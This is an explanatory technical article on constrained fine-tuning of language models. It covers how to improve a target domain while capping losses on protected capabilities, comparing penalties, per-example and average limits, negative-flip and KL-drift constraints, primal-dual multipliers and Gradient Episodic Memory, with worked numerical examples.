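# Constrained fine-tuning: improving a model in one domain while limiting losses elsewhere

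## Why training on one task can damage others

Constrained fine-tuning means training an existing AI model further so that it improves in one area while its losses in other areas stay within a preset limit. The area to improve, such as medical questions or a rare programming language, is the target domain. An ability the model must keep, such as general coding skill or the refusal of harmful requests, is a protected capability. The tolerance is the largest loss of a protected capability that the developer will accept, measured against a reference model, usually the model before the new training. A limit is needed because a neural network that learns new material can abruptly lose what it learned before. McCloskey and Cohen described this effect in 1989, and researchers call it catastrophic forgetting, or just forgetting.

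### What fine-tuning changes

A language model is a mathematical function with millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. It computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word) in a text, and writes by drawing one token at a time from those probabilities. Pretraining sets the weights using an enormous body of text. Fine-tuning then adjusts these weights using a smaller, more selective body of data. It usually adds no new weights, so the same ones, somewhat altered, have to produce both the old behaviour and the new.

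The size of a change to a model's weights poorly predicts its effect on the model's outputs. Shiromani (2026), in *What a Weight Update Buys*, compared successive released versions of several open models. Supervised fine-tuning stages had changed the weights by about 15% of their overall size, and reinforcement learning stages by roughly 0.1%. By Shiromani's measure, the supervised changes affected outputs only about five times as strongly as random changes of the same size, while the reinforcement learning changes affected them about 400 to 1,500 times as strongly.

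Those are the two main kinds of fine-tuning. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to imitate given answers. As Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explains, it uses the same loss as pretraining, except that only the answer counts and not the prompt. In reinforcement learning the model writes its own answers, a checker or a second model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, set the two objectives side by side. With x for the prompt, y for the answer and π(y|x) for the probability that the model gives to the answer, training minimises:

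- supervised: the average of −log π(y|x), where the dataset supplies y
- reinforcement: the average of −A(x,y) · log π(y|x), where the model itself writes y

The factor A, the advantage, is the answer's score relative to other answers to the same prompt. For a maths problem, a supervised dataset holds one worked solution, and training raises the probability of each token in it, even if the solution's style is very different from the model's own. Under reinforcement learning, the model might write eight solutions, three of them correct, and training makes those three more likely and the other five less likely.

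### Loss and accuracy

The quantity −log π(y|x) is the cross-entropy loss. It is zero when the model gives the right answer a probability of 1, and it grows without bound as that probability nears 0. The loss varies smoothly with the weights, so it has a gradient, which lists how fast the loss would change if each weight moved a little. A training step moves every weight a short way against the gradient.

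People mostly care about an evaluation metric such as accuracy, the share of questions a model answers correctly, rather than cross-entropy. But accuracy changes only when an answer flips between right and wrong, so a tiny change to the weights nearly always leaves it unchanged, and its gradient is zero almost everywhere. Training therefore uses cross-entropy as a surrogate loss, a smooth substitute for the metric.

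The two can diverge. Suppose a test has four questions with two possible answers each, and the model picks the answer it gives the higher probability. The table shows the probability it assigns to the right answer before fine-tuning and after each of two hypothetical updates.

| | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 | Mean loss | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.61 | 75% |
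| First update | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.01 | 1.23 | 75% |
| Second update | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.61 | 50% |

The first update doubles the loss without changing any answers, because the model now assigns a very high probability to the one wrong answer it was already giving. The second leaves the loss unchanged but lowers accuracy from 75% to 50%, because the probability of the correct answer to the third question has fallen just below 0.5. If the second update had also raised the probabilities of the correct answers to the first two questions to 0.95, the loss would have fallen to 0.38, which would look like an improvement even though accuracy had still dropped to 50%.

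The first pattern is common in practice. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) reported it for image classifiers, where the error rate on the CIFAR-100 test fell from 29% to 27% during a period of training in which the loss got worse. Li, Fan and colleagues explain how this can happen in *Why Does Train–Validation Separation Emerge?* (2026). If training scales up all of a model's raw scores together, its predictions stay the same but its confidence grows, which raises the loss on wrong answers. *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners* (2025) gives another reason for multiple-choice tests. The mark depends only on whether the right option scores better than the others, and the gap between them can widen even as the right option's own loss rises.

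In *When Mean CE Fails*, Guo, Dennis and colleagues (2026) taught a small Qwen model 120 invented facts. Between the fifth and twelfth passes through the data, the mean loss on held-out questions rose by 60%, but the failure rate rose only from 12.4% to 15.2%. A few tokens with very high loss raised the mean, while the median loss stayed near zero. A developer who had capped the mean loss would have rejected a model that was nearly as good as before.

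### How the damage happens

Forgetting follows from the training step itself. Yang, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Parameter Learning*, derive it in a few lines. Write g_new for the gradient of the new task's loss, g_old for the gradient of an old task's loss, and η for the step size. The step subtracts η · g_new from the weights. To a first approximation, the old task's loss then changes by

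−η · (g_old · g_new),

where the dot stands for the inner product: multiply the two gradients weight by weight and add up the results. With only two weights, let g_new be (1, 2), g_old be (1, −2) and η be 0.01. The new task's loss falls by 0.05. The inner product of the two gradients is 1 − 4 = −3, so the old task's loss rises by 0.03. Moving the first weight helped both tasks, and moving the second helped one at the other's expense.

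The step uses only g_new, which carries no information about the old tasks, so ordinary fine-tuning does nothing to avoid directions that harm them (a negative inner product) or favor directions that help them (a positive one). The formula holds for one small step, and a real run takes hundreds or thousands, but it still has some predictive power. Yang and colleagues took questions that a model had answered correctly and for which the inner product was negative, then compared the third with the most negative values to the third with values closest to zero. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model got 36.0% of the first group and 0.9% of the second wrong after fine-tuning. The gap was much smaller for a Llama model tested on medical questions, which got 12.6% and 11.1% wrong.

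If training on one task damages another by changing weights they share, protecting those weights should reduce the damage. *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2026) tested this by identifying the components that two tasks both rely on, freezing them, and training only the rest on the first task. Performance on the second task was better than under ordinary fine-tuning for every model and pair of tasks, by 2% to 84%. This suggests that changes to shared components do cause some of the damage, though at the low end of that range they can explain only a little of it.

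Another remedy is to supply the missing information by storing gradients from old tasks. *Mitigating Forgetting in Continual Learning with Selective Gradient Projection* (2026) proves that removing the part of each step that lies along these gradients cancels the first-order damage, but only for tasks whose gradients the store covers. Forgetting is also not inevitable. Marek, Cho and colleagues find in *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) that it depends largely on whether the training objective includes past data and whether the model has spare capacity.

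Much of this work measures how far a model has moved by its outputs, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For two probability distributions P and Q over the same possible outputs it is

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) · log [P(x) / Q(x)],

summed over every output x. It is zero when the two agree exactly and positive otherwise. If the reference model gives two answers probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and the updated model gives them 0.9 and 0.1, the divergence from reference to update is 0.31. Taken the other way round it is 0.23, so the order matters. An update to 0.49 and 0.51 has a divergence of only 0.02, yet it changes which answer the model prefers. Like cross-entropy, KL divergence is smooth and useful in training, and like cross-entropy it is not accuracy.

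Shenfeld and colleagues found that reinforcement learning caused less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning at equal performance on the new task. The amount of forgetting tracked the KL divergence between the original and fine-tuned models, measured on the new task alone. A simple curve fitted to that divergence accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting in a toy image task and 71% in language models, whereas the size of the weight change was not a consistent predictor. They attribute the difference to reinforcement learning training a model on its own answers, which pushes it only towards things it was already fairly likely to write. In the toy task, supervised training on labels chosen to minimise the divergence caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning, which suggests that the choice of answers matters more than the algorithm.

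*Retaining by Doing* (2025) treats supervised fine-tuning as minimising forward KL divergence and reinforcement learning as minimising reverse KL divergence. Forward KL favours covering every likely output, so supervised fine-tuning is usually expected to preserve more of what the model already does. In a simplified simulation, it can preserve more when the starting distribution has a single peak. Reinforcement learning preserved more when the distribution had several peaks, which is probably closer to a language model.

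*Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) adds that KL divergence alone does not fully predict forgetting, and that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting but learns the new task more slowly. Choosing reinforcement learning may reduce the damage, but it does not guarantee a limit on it. *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* (2026) tracked individual test prompts in the domains being trained and found that success rates on some of them dropped during training and did not recover.

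### A penalty is not a limit

The usual way to limit the damage is to subtract a penalty, some multiple of the harm, from the gain and train to maximize the result. *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (2016) did this by penalizing changes to each weight according to its importance for the old task, with one coefficient to set how much the old task counts overall. Reinforcement learning on language models commonly subtracts β times the KL divergence from the reference model. This term is a penalty, although people often call it a constraint, because β sets how much each unit of divergence lowers the objective but does not cap the total divergence.

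In a hypothetical example, run A gains 20 points in the target domain and loses 8 on a protected capability, while run B gains 11 and loses 1. A penalty that weighs gains and losses equally favors A, with a net score of 12 to B's 10. A constraint that allows a loss of at most 2 points rules out A regardless of its gain, leaving B.

A heavier penalty would also have picked B. The switch comes once a lost point counts for more than about 1.29 gained points, but nobody could have known that figure before seeing the results. One of the main complaints in *Position* (Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien, 2025) is that a coefficient sets how much one quantity counts against another, not the level either will reach, so reaching a given level takes trial and error, with a full training run for each trial. In an example where half of a network's weights had to be zero, the search took seven runs.

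Sometimes no penalty coefficient selects the same run as the constraint. Suppose we add a run C that gains 12 points and loses 2. C now has the largest gain within the tolerance, so the constraint selects it. For C to score higher than B under a penalty, each lost point must count for less than 1 gained point. For C to score higher than A, each lost point must count for more than 1.33, so no coefficient selects C. Ramirez and colleagues prove that the same thing can happen in continuous problems whenever the curve of best available trade-offs bends inward, and with neural networks there is generally no way to know in advance whether it does.

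They do not argue for using constraints everywhere. When a harm should be discouraged but has no clear threshold between acceptable and unacceptable, a penalty describes the problem better and is simpler to run. They also concede that a model can meet a constraint on its training data and break it on new data, a weakness that penalties share. Their case seems sound for non-negotiable requirements. Raising a tolerance from 2 points to 5 visibly changes the requirement, whereas a developer can pass off lowering a penalty coefficient as routine tuning.

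Deciding to limit damage to performance on other tasks, rather than penalize it, leaves three harder questions. The first is how to define the limit, since loss, KL divergence and accuracy can each change without the others changing. The second is how training can enforce the limit on the scores people care about, since most of them have no usable gradient. The third is when no model can meet the limit, however long it trains.

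## Theory: ways to write protection as a constraint

Write θ for a model's weights, θ_ref for the weights of the reference model, L_target(θ) for the loss in the target domain and L_i(θ) for the loss on the i-th protected capability. If there are m protected capabilities with tolerances ε_1 to ε_m, constrained fine-tuning is the problem

minimise L_target(θ) subject to L_i(θ) − L_i(θ_ref) ≤ ε_i for i = 1, …, m.

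A model that meets all m inequalities is feasible. Suppose the reference model has a loss of 0.80 on coding and 0.30 on refusing harmful requests, with tolerances of 0.02 and 0. Every model with a coding loss of at most 0.82 and a refusal loss of at most 0.30 is feasible, and the goal of training is to find the one that does best on medical questions. Gradient Episodic Memory, a 2017 method, put such limits on the losses on earlier tasks.

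The left-hand side of a constraint can be something other than a loss. Cotter, Jiang and colleagues (2018), in *Optimization with Non-Differentiable Constraints*, write each constraint as g_i(θ) ≤ 0, where g_i can be any quantity computed from the model, such as a shortfall in accuracy or the share of answers that changed. Xiao, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *CurvDelta*, use a KL divergence from the original model. The choice matters because each form allows some damage that another would prevent.

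### Relative limits and absolute floors

The inequality above is a relative limit because it compares the new model with a reference. An absolute floor requires a fixed level regardless of what the old model achieved. Cotter and colleagues include both among their goals for classifiers. "Minimum accuracy" requires a preset accuracy on every group of examples, while "not worse off" requires the new classifier to be at least as accurate on each group as the one it replaces. For language models, *Constraint-Rectified Training for Efficient Chain-of-Thought* (2026) uses a relative limit, allowing accuracy to fall at most ε below the reference model's. In *Every Sample Counts*, Hounie, Boero and Ribeiro (2026) set a floor on the probability of refusing unsafe prompts.

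A floor suits a requirement that comes from outside, such as a safety standard. It protects poorly when the model starts well above it, because a model at 90% with a floor of 80% can lose 10 points and still comply. If the model starts at 70%, the same floor requires an improvement that may not be achievable. A relative limit can always be met, because the reference model itself meets it. *Beyond Average Safety* (Entesari and Fazlyab, 2026) gives another reason to prefer relative limits: subtracting the reference model's loss separates the damage done by fine-tuning from the difficulty of the prompt. But a relative limit also allows the reference model's faults to persist. If the reference model refuses only 60% of harmful requests, a fine-tuned model that refuses 59% is within a one-point tolerance.

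The losses allowed by a relative limit can also add up over repeated updates. If each release may lose one point against the release before it, ten releases may lose ten points in total. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (2019) studies this kind of gradual decline, which it calls "bio-creep". In its simulations, bio-creep regularly occurred under approval policies without error-rate guarantees. Comparing every update with the same fixed reference model, or adding a floor to the relative limit, would prevent the accumulation.

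The tolerance also needs a unit. A drop of two percentage points is 2.5% of the original score if accuracy starts at 80%, but 20% if it starts at 10%. Published work uses both percentage points and percentages of the original score, so a "5% drop" can mean different things in different papers.

### One limit on the average, or one per capability

A developer who wants to protect many capabilities can limit the average loss across them or the loss on each one. One of the rules for choosing between fine-tuning runs in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (Joshi, Srebro and Malach, 2026) limits the average. It picks the run with the largest gain on the new task, provided that mean accuracy over nine protected capabilities has fallen by no more than ε. With ε at 2 points, one capability could fall by 18 points if the other eight stayed the same, and by more if some of them improved.

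In *CFA*, Kumar, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found training runs in which the average score hid a large loss on one benchmark. They trained Qwen3-VL, a family of models that take images and text, by reinforcement learning on one domain at a time, then tested ten benchmarks outside that domain. In one run, the average score rose by 0.4% while accuracy on a counting benchmark fell from 82.5% to 49.1%. Of the 68 runs that learned their domain well enough to compare, 20 lost more than a fifth of their score on their worst benchmark while their average fell by less than 5%, because improvements on reasoning tests offset the losses.

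Seven of the ten benchmarks were the worst-hit in at least one run, so watching only one sensitive benchmark, picked beforehand, would not have helped. Kumar and colleagues therefore report the mean change over the k worst-hit benchmarks, for every k from one to ten. They use this mean to measure damage, but a developer could also put a limit on it. With k = 1, that is equivalent to putting the same limit on every benchmark.

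Averages are less misleading when capabilities rise and fall together. Joshi and colleagues found strong correlations between most of the nine capabilities they measured when fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on science questions. Measuring only three of them (general knowledge, mathematics and refusal of harmful prompts) was enough to select the same training settings as measuring all nine, and this held on two further tasks. Their experiments used text models and supervised training or self-distillation, so the results don't contradict those of Kumar and colleagues. They suggest that the case for separate limits depends on the model and the training method. Separate limits would be safer for a developer who hasn't checked the correlations.

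Separate limits are vulnerable to noise in the test scores. In the tests by Kumar and colleagues, the base model's counting score had a standard deviation of 3.4 points from the choice of test questions alone. A tolerance of 2 points on that benchmark would reject some undamaged models and pass some damaged ones, and with dozens of such limits, at least one false alarm becomes likely. Larger test sets reduce the noise, and a safety margin can allow for it. *Calibrated Data-Dependent Constraints with Exact Satisfaction Guarantees* (2023) shows how to choose a margin so that, with enough data, a limit on an average holds on new data with a chosen probability.

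Neither form protects a capability for which the developer has no test.

### Means, shares and single examples

The same problem occurs within a single capability, because its loss is also an average over examples. Suppose fine-tuning leaves the loss unchanged on 95% of harmful prompts and raises it by 1.0 on the other 5%. The mean rises by only 0.05, but on the affected prompts the probability of the safe answer falls by a factor of about 2.7, for example from 0.60 to 0.22.

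Entesari and Fazlyab prove more generally that if a constraint caps the mean rise at μ, a share α of the examples can still worsen by more than τ whenever α · τ is less than μ. With a cap of 0.05, just under 10% of examples could each worsen by more than 0.5, even if no example improves. If half the examples improve by 1.0 and half worsen by 1.0, the mean does not change.

Let Δ_j be the rise in loss on example j, out of n examples. The designer can limit

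- the mean: (1/n) · Σ Δ_j ≤ ε
- every example: Δ_j ≤ ε for all j
- the share that degrade too far: (number of examples with Δ_j > τ) / n ≤ α

Entesari and Fazlyab argue for the limit on the share, which they call a chance constraint. They set τ to 0.1 and α to 5% in their main experiments. The table applies all three limits to three hypothetical updates, each tested on 100 prompts.

| Update | Mean at most 0.05 | Every rise at most 0.1 | At most 2% of prompts rise by more than 0.1 |
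|---|---|---|---|
| 5 prompts worsen by 1.0 | passes | fails | fails |
| 1 prompt worsens by 4.0 | passes | fails | passes |
| All 100 worsen by 0.08 | fails | passes | passes |

The middle row illustrates Hounie and colleagues' objection to limits on the share. Such a limit counts violations regardless of their size, so the few examples it exempts can get arbitrarily worse. A rise of 4.0 divides the probability of the safe answer by about 55. Hounie and colleagues instead put a limit on every example.

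Applying a limit to every example can be too strict. Some examples conflict with the target task, others are outliers, and a single wrongly labelled prompt could rule out every useful model. Hounie and colleagues therefore relax the limit on individual examples, with a penalty for doing so. A narrower option is to reserve strict limits for a few critical cases. In *Satisfying Real-world Goals with Dataset Constraints*, Goh, Cotter and colleagues (2016) propose requiring a set proportion of correct answers on a small collection of "egregious examples", which would be especially embarrassing to get wrong. They advise extreme care even with these, because sometimes no model can satisfy such constraints.

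The last row of the table shows the opposite weakness. Limits on single examples and on shares fail to detect slight damage spread over all the examples, which a limit on the mean does detect. Since the forms miss different kinds of damage, a developer might reasonably combine a limit on the mean with one on the share.

### Changed answers and negative flips

A limit on losses does not determine which answers change. In 2016, Goh and colleagues proposed also limiting churn, the share of examples on which a new classifier's prediction differs from that of the classifier already in use. They did this partly to reduce the number of labelled examples needed for testing. Suppose the deployed model is 70% accurate and its replacement 75%. At best, the two disagree on 5% of examples and the new model is right on all of those, so about a dozen labelled examples are enough to show that it is better.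 But they might disagree on 55%, with the old model right on 25% of all examples and the new one on 30%. Showing the same improvement would then take close to 1,000 labels.

Measuring churn requires only the two models' predictions, so a developer can limit it on a large unlabelled dataset. But it counts corrected mistakes as changes, so a 3% churn limit rules out any accuracy gain above 3 points on the same data. Cotter and colleagues suggested limiting only the changes that turn a right answer into a wrong one, which requires labels.

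*Positive-Congruent Training* later gave these changes their usual name. A negative flip, as *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) defines it, is an example that the old model classified correctly and the new one gets wrong, and a positive flip is the reverse. The negative flip rate is the number of negative flips divided by the number of all examples. The two kinds of flip determine the change in accuracy:

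change in accuracy = positive flip rate − negative flip rate.

If an update loses 80 correct answers out of 1,000 and gains 80 others, accuracy stays the same, but the negative flip rate is 8%. Zhang (2026), in *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers*, reports a milder case. Training a model to decline unanswerable questions lowered its accuracy on 5,626 ordinary questions by only 0.37 points, because it lost 62 correct answers and gained 41.

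The equation implies that limiting negative flips to 2% also limits the fall in accuracy to 2 points, whereas an accuracy limit puts no useful cap on flips. Comparing flip rates needs some care, however, because the rate can never exceed the new model's error rate, as *Measuring and Reducing Model Update Regression in Structured Prediction for NLP* (2022) points out. A model that is 98% accurate has a negative flip rate of at most 2% even if all its errors are new. Dividing the flip rate by the error rate gives the share of errors that are new.

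Xie, Lai and colleagues (2021), in *Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!*, turned the idea into a training problem for language models. Simply retraining the same BERT model with a different random seed produced negative flip rates of 2.3% to 4.2% on four language tests, although accuracy moved by less than a point. They began with the strictest constraint:

minimise the new model's loss subject to negative flip rate = 0.

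Since this would be hard to satisfy, they loosened it to a flip rate of at most C. The flip rate has no usable gradient, so they then replaced it with R_soft, a smooth measure of the distance between the old and new models, usually the KL divergence between their predictions. Finally they moved the constraint into the objective:

minimise loss + α · (R_soft − C).

Minimising R_soft is a form of distillation, which trains a model to match another model's output probabilities. Here the old model is the teacher. Fixing α turns the limit into a penalty, because the term α · C is then a constant with no effect on the gradient, and training proceeds in the same way whether C is 1% or 10%. *Churn Reduction via Distillation* (2021) shows an equivalence between distillation and training under a churn constraint, which supports the method, but only with the right α.

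The results fit this reading. When Xie and colleagues retrained the same kind of model, distillation reduced the average negative flip rate over seven tests from 4.31% to 2.99%, although the rate rose on two of them.

Open-ended answers are rarely just right or wrong, so a flip needs a different definition. *FlipGuard* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) defines a negative flip as a case where a reward model (a model trained to score answers as people would) scores the new answer more than ε below the old one. The count depends heavily on the judge. For one of the paper's models, fine-tuned without added protection, the share of answers counted as negative flips was 55.9% with the reward model as judge, 39.9% with GPT-4 Turbo and 24.1% with Llama 3. The model would have met a 30% limit with Llama 3 as judge but exceeded it with either of the others.

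### Limits on drift

Apart from churn, the limits so far concern how well the model performs. A drift limit bounds how far the model moves from the reference, in its outputs or its weights, whether the movement is good or bad. Xiao and colleagues measure the KL divergence between the original and updated models on a sample of general web text and require it to stay below ε. This needs no labels or test questions, and it can preserve behaviour that nobody thought to test. *Towards Continual Learning* (2026) describes medical fine-tuning that improved answer accuracy but sharply shortened the model's reasoning, which an accuracy limit would not have detected. A method that kept the model closer to the original also kept its responses near their original length.

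For any task scored between 0 and 1, *TMS* (2026) proves that the expected score changes by at most the average of √(2D), where D is the KL divergence of the new model's answers from the old model's on each prompt. This bound is loose. A divergence of 0.02 on every prompt allows a change of up to 20 points, and guaranteeing a change of at most 2 points requires a divergence of no more than 0.0002. That limit applies to the whole answer, so a 500-token answer could diverge by an average of only 0.0000004 per token. A limit that tight would probably prevent most useful learning.

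The bound also applies only to the prompts on which D is measured, so a small divergence on web text doesn't guarantee that refusals or coding ability are preserved. Kumar and colleagues show that, for small changes, a drift of at most ε on the measured inputs keeps the drift on a protected capability below κ · ε. κ depends on how strongly the weight changes that would affect that capability also change the model's outputs on the measured inputs. If those outputs don't change at all, κ is infinite and there is no protection. When Kumar and colleagues penalised drift on a curated set of real examples, the model kept its skill at reading text in images, which the set represented, but got worse at answering questions about diagrams, which it didn't represent.

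Without a useful guarantee, a drift limit has to rely on an observed relationship between drift and damage, and the evidence for one is mixed. Shenfeld and colleagues reported a close link, but *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) found a moderate positive correlation on one dataset and often a negative one on another, although each correlation rested on only six runs. For compressed models, *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024) reports that KL divergence tracks flips closely. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (2026) compared 802 compressed or otherwise altered models and found that the number of token choices that change at a given divergence depends on the text, with fewer changes on maths problems than on ordinary prose. If fine-tuned models behave the same way, a single KL limit would correspond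 to different flip rates for different capabilities.

A drift limit can also forbid harmless change. KL divergence treats all tokens as unrelated, so, as Kumar and colleagues note, it penalises a harmless paraphrase as heavily as a mistake in meaning. Some drift may even be welcome. *CapTrack* (2026) notes that terser answers with less varied formatting might be a loss in open conversation but an advantage where users want short, standard answers. *Towards Continual Learning* added a KL penalty to supervised fine-tuning and found no good setting. A weak penalty failed to reduce forgetting, and a stronger one held back learning without preserving earlier abilities.

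Distance in weights is even easier to compute, but further experiments confirm that it predicts damage poorly. Joshi and colleagues tracked three standard measures of it during training and found that they did not differ noticeably between runs with and without catastrophic forgetting. Kumar and colleagues trained a small network on pictures of clothing and then on handwritten digits. With a penalty on distance in weights, accuracy on clothing fell from 88.7% to about 18%, whereas training the network to match its old outputs on stored clothing pictures kept accuracy at 86.6%. A tight enough cap on distance would have prevented the loss, but it would also have prevented the network from learning the new task.

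A better measure weights each direction of movement by its effect on the outputs. For small changes Δθ, Xiao and colleagues approximate the KL divergence by

½ · Δθᵀ G Δθ,

where the matrix G records how sharply the divergence curves upwards in each direction. With two weights that do not interact and curvatures of 100 and 0.01, moving the first by 0.1 costs 0.5 and moving the second by 0.1 costs 0.00005. A limit on this quantity leaves the second weight almost free. The approximation holds only near the starting point, however, and Kumar and colleagues found that reinforcement learning left the region where they could vouch for it within about 120 steps. In one of their runs, a penalty built on curvature measured once at the start let accuracy on a document-reading test fall from 64.4% to 3.8%.

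## Theory: enforcing a constraint on a differentiable loss

Ordinary training follows only the gradient of the target loss, so nothing keeps it within a limit on other losses. If the limit applies to cross-entropy or KL divergence, training can also use the gradient of that quantity. A developer can add the protected losses to the objective with coefficients that adjust during training, remove the harmful part of each step, or calculate in advance a region of model weights where every model meets the limit and keep training inside it.

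### Multipliers

Write s_i(θ) for the amount by which a model exceeds the i-th limit:

s_i(θ) = L_i(θ) − L_i(θ_ref) − ε_i.

It is positive when the model breaks the limit and negative when there is room to spare. Each constraint gets a multiplier λ_i, a number that cannot fall below zero, and the Lagrangian combines everything into one objective:

ℒ(θ, λ) = L_target(θ) + Σ λ_i · s_i(θ).

If the multipliers stayed fixed, this would be an ordinary penalty. Primal-dual training changes them as it goes, alternating between two updates with step sizes η_p and η_d:

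- the model: θ ← θ − η_p · ∇ℒ(θ, λ), where ∇ℒ is the gradient with respect to the weights
- the multipliers: λ_i ← max(0, λ_i + η_d · s_i(θ))

Each limit's multiplier rises while the model breaks that limit, so later updates give more weight to the protected loss. The multiplier falls while the loss is below the limit, and it reaches zero if the limit doesn't affect the result. *Lagrangian Duality for Constrained Deep Learning* (Fioretto, Tran and colleagues, 2020) used this scheme to train networks that predict good settings for power grids and gas pipelines, updating the multipliers once per pass through the training data.

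An example with a single weight θ shows the updates at work. Let the old task's loss be θ², so the reference model at θ = 0 is perfect at it, and let the target loss be (θ − 1)², which is lowest at θ = 1. The problem is

minimise (θ − 1)² subject to θ² ≤ ε.

The Lagrangian is (θ − 1)² + λ(θ² − ε). Setting its derivative with respect to θ to zero gives θ = 1/(1 + λ), so a larger multiplier holds the model closer to the reference. Since the unconstrained optimum breaks the limit for any ε below 1, the best feasible model sits exactly on the limit, at θ = √ε. The multiplier that produces it is

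λ = (1 − √ε)/√ε.

A tolerance of 0.25 gives θ = 0.5 and λ = 1, and a tolerance of 0.04 gives θ = 0.2 and λ = 4. Primal-dual training does not require knowing these values beforehand. The table shows its steps for ε = 0.25 and a multiplier step size of 2, assuming that the model trains to the minimum of the Lagrangian in each round.

| Round | Multiplier | θ | Old-task loss | Excess over the limit |
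|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | +0.75 |
| 2 | 1.50 | 0.40 | 0.16 | −0.09 |
| 3 | 1.32 | 0.43 | 0.19 | −0.06 |
| 4 | 1.19 | 0.46 | 0.21 | −0.04 |
| 5 | 1.11 | 0.47 | 0.23 | −0.02 |

The first round gives the old task no weight, so the model breaks the limit badly. The multiplier then overshoots and falls back towards 1. A developer who stopped after the second round would have a model that meets the limit but gains less than it could. With a neural network, each round is only a few gradient steps on noisy batches, so the model can cross the limit many times and may never settle.

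### Multipliers as prices

In the example, the lowest target loss that a feasible model can reach is (1 − √ε)². Its derivative with respect to ε is −(1 − √ε)/√ε, the negative of the multiplier. The multiplier is therefore the rate at which the target loss falls as the tolerance ε increases. Raising the tolerance by 0.01 lowers the target loss by about 0.01 at ε = 0.25, where the multiplier is 1, and by about 0.037 at ε = 0.04, where it is 4. The rate falls as the tolerance increases, so the multiplier gives a good estimate only for small changes.

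A developer with several limits can use the multipliers to see which ones most restrict the target domain. If training ends with a multiplier of 4 on coding and 0.1 on refusals, the coding limit is the main restriction, and relaxing the refusal limit would improve the target domain by almost nothing.

Elenter, Javidi and colleagues (2023), in *Primal Dual Continual Learning*, prove a version of this for neural networks that learn a series of tasks. They cap the average loss on each earlier task k at a level ε_k. If the cap on one task loosens by γ, the best target loss improves by at most

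λ_k · γ + ω.

The error term ω shrinks as the network can represent more functions and as more examples of the old tasks become available. With a small network or few stored examples, the multiplier is an unreliable estimate of how much the objective would change if the constraint were tightened or loosened.

A network that learns tasks in sequence can often keep only a small buffer of old examples for replay. Elenter and colleagues use the multipliers to decide how many examples to keep from each task. They divide half the buffer equally and the other half in proportion to the multipliers, reasoning that a task with a high multiplier is hard to retain. (The task just learned has no constraint yet, so they calculate a stand-in multiplier for it.) With room for 1,200 examples and three tasks whose multipliers are 4, 2 and 0, the tasks get 600, 400 and 200 places. The equal half ensures that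 the buffer includes examples from tasks that are easy to retain now but may conflict with a later one.

The experiments used handwritten digits, small photographs, spoken commands and abdominal CT scans. Using the multipliers to weight each old task's loss worked better than fixed weights, and dividing the buffer unevenly improved results further. Accuracy was comparatively high and forgetting low in nearly all settings, but results were modest on the speech task with a small buffer, and in some settings no method clearly beat plain replay.

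They also tried giving every stored example its own limit, and so its own multiplier, and kept the examples with the largest multipliers. This helped less reliably. A large multiplier can indicate either an informative example near the boundary between two classes or a mislabelled one. Good multipliers are also harder to find with many more constraints.

### Altering the gradient

Another approach leaves the target loss unchanged and corrects each training step. *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning* (Lopez-Paz and Ranzato, 2017) introduced the best-known method of this kind, Gradient Episodic Memory (GEM), for networks that learn tasks one after another. GEM stores some examples from each old task and imposes a relative limit with zero tolerance, so the loss on those examples may not rise above its level when the new task began.

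Checking that limit directly would mean keeping the old model for comparison. GEM replaces it with a condition on each step, based on the inner product of gradients introduced earlier. If g_k is the gradient of the loss on old task k, a small step along −g̃ does not raise that loss, to a first approximation, as long as

g̃ · g_k ≥ 0 for every old task k.

If the target gradient g already satisfies this, GEM uses it unchanged. Otherwise it uses the closest vector that does:

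minimise ½ ‖g − g̃‖² subject to g̃ · g_k ≥ 0 for every k.

With one old task the answer takes two lines. The Lagrangian of this small problem is ½ ‖g − g̃‖² − v · (g̃ · g_k), with its own multiplier v, and setting its derivative to zero gives g̃ = g + v · g_k. Choosing v so that g̃ · g_k is exactly zero gives

v = −(g · g_k) / ‖g_k‖².

In the earlier two-weight example, the target gradient was (1, 2), the old task's gradient was (1, −2) and the step size was 0.01. The inner product is −3 and ‖g_k‖² is 5, so v is 0.6 and the corrected gradient is (1.6, 0.8). The old task's loss stays level instead of rising by 0.03, and the target loss falls by 0.032 instead of 0.05.

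With several old tasks, g̃ = g + Σ v_k · g_k, and the multipliers solve a quadratic program:

minimise ½ vᵀGGᵀv + (Gg)ᵀv subject to v ≥ 0,

where each row of G is one old task's gradient. Zhou and Li (2021), in *A Fixed Version of Quadratic Program in Gradient Episodic Memory*, corrected problems in the original derivation. The program has one unknown per old task, not one per weight, so it is quick to solve. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato's image network had 1.1 million weights, but the program never had more than 19 unknowns. Most of the cost lies in computing every old task's gradient at every step. A later variant, A-GEM, avoids this by using a single gradient from a random sample of all the old examples. As *Improved Schemes for Episodic Memory-based Lifelong Learning* (2019) describes it, A-GEM only stops the average old loss from rising, so it has the usual weakness of a limit on an average.

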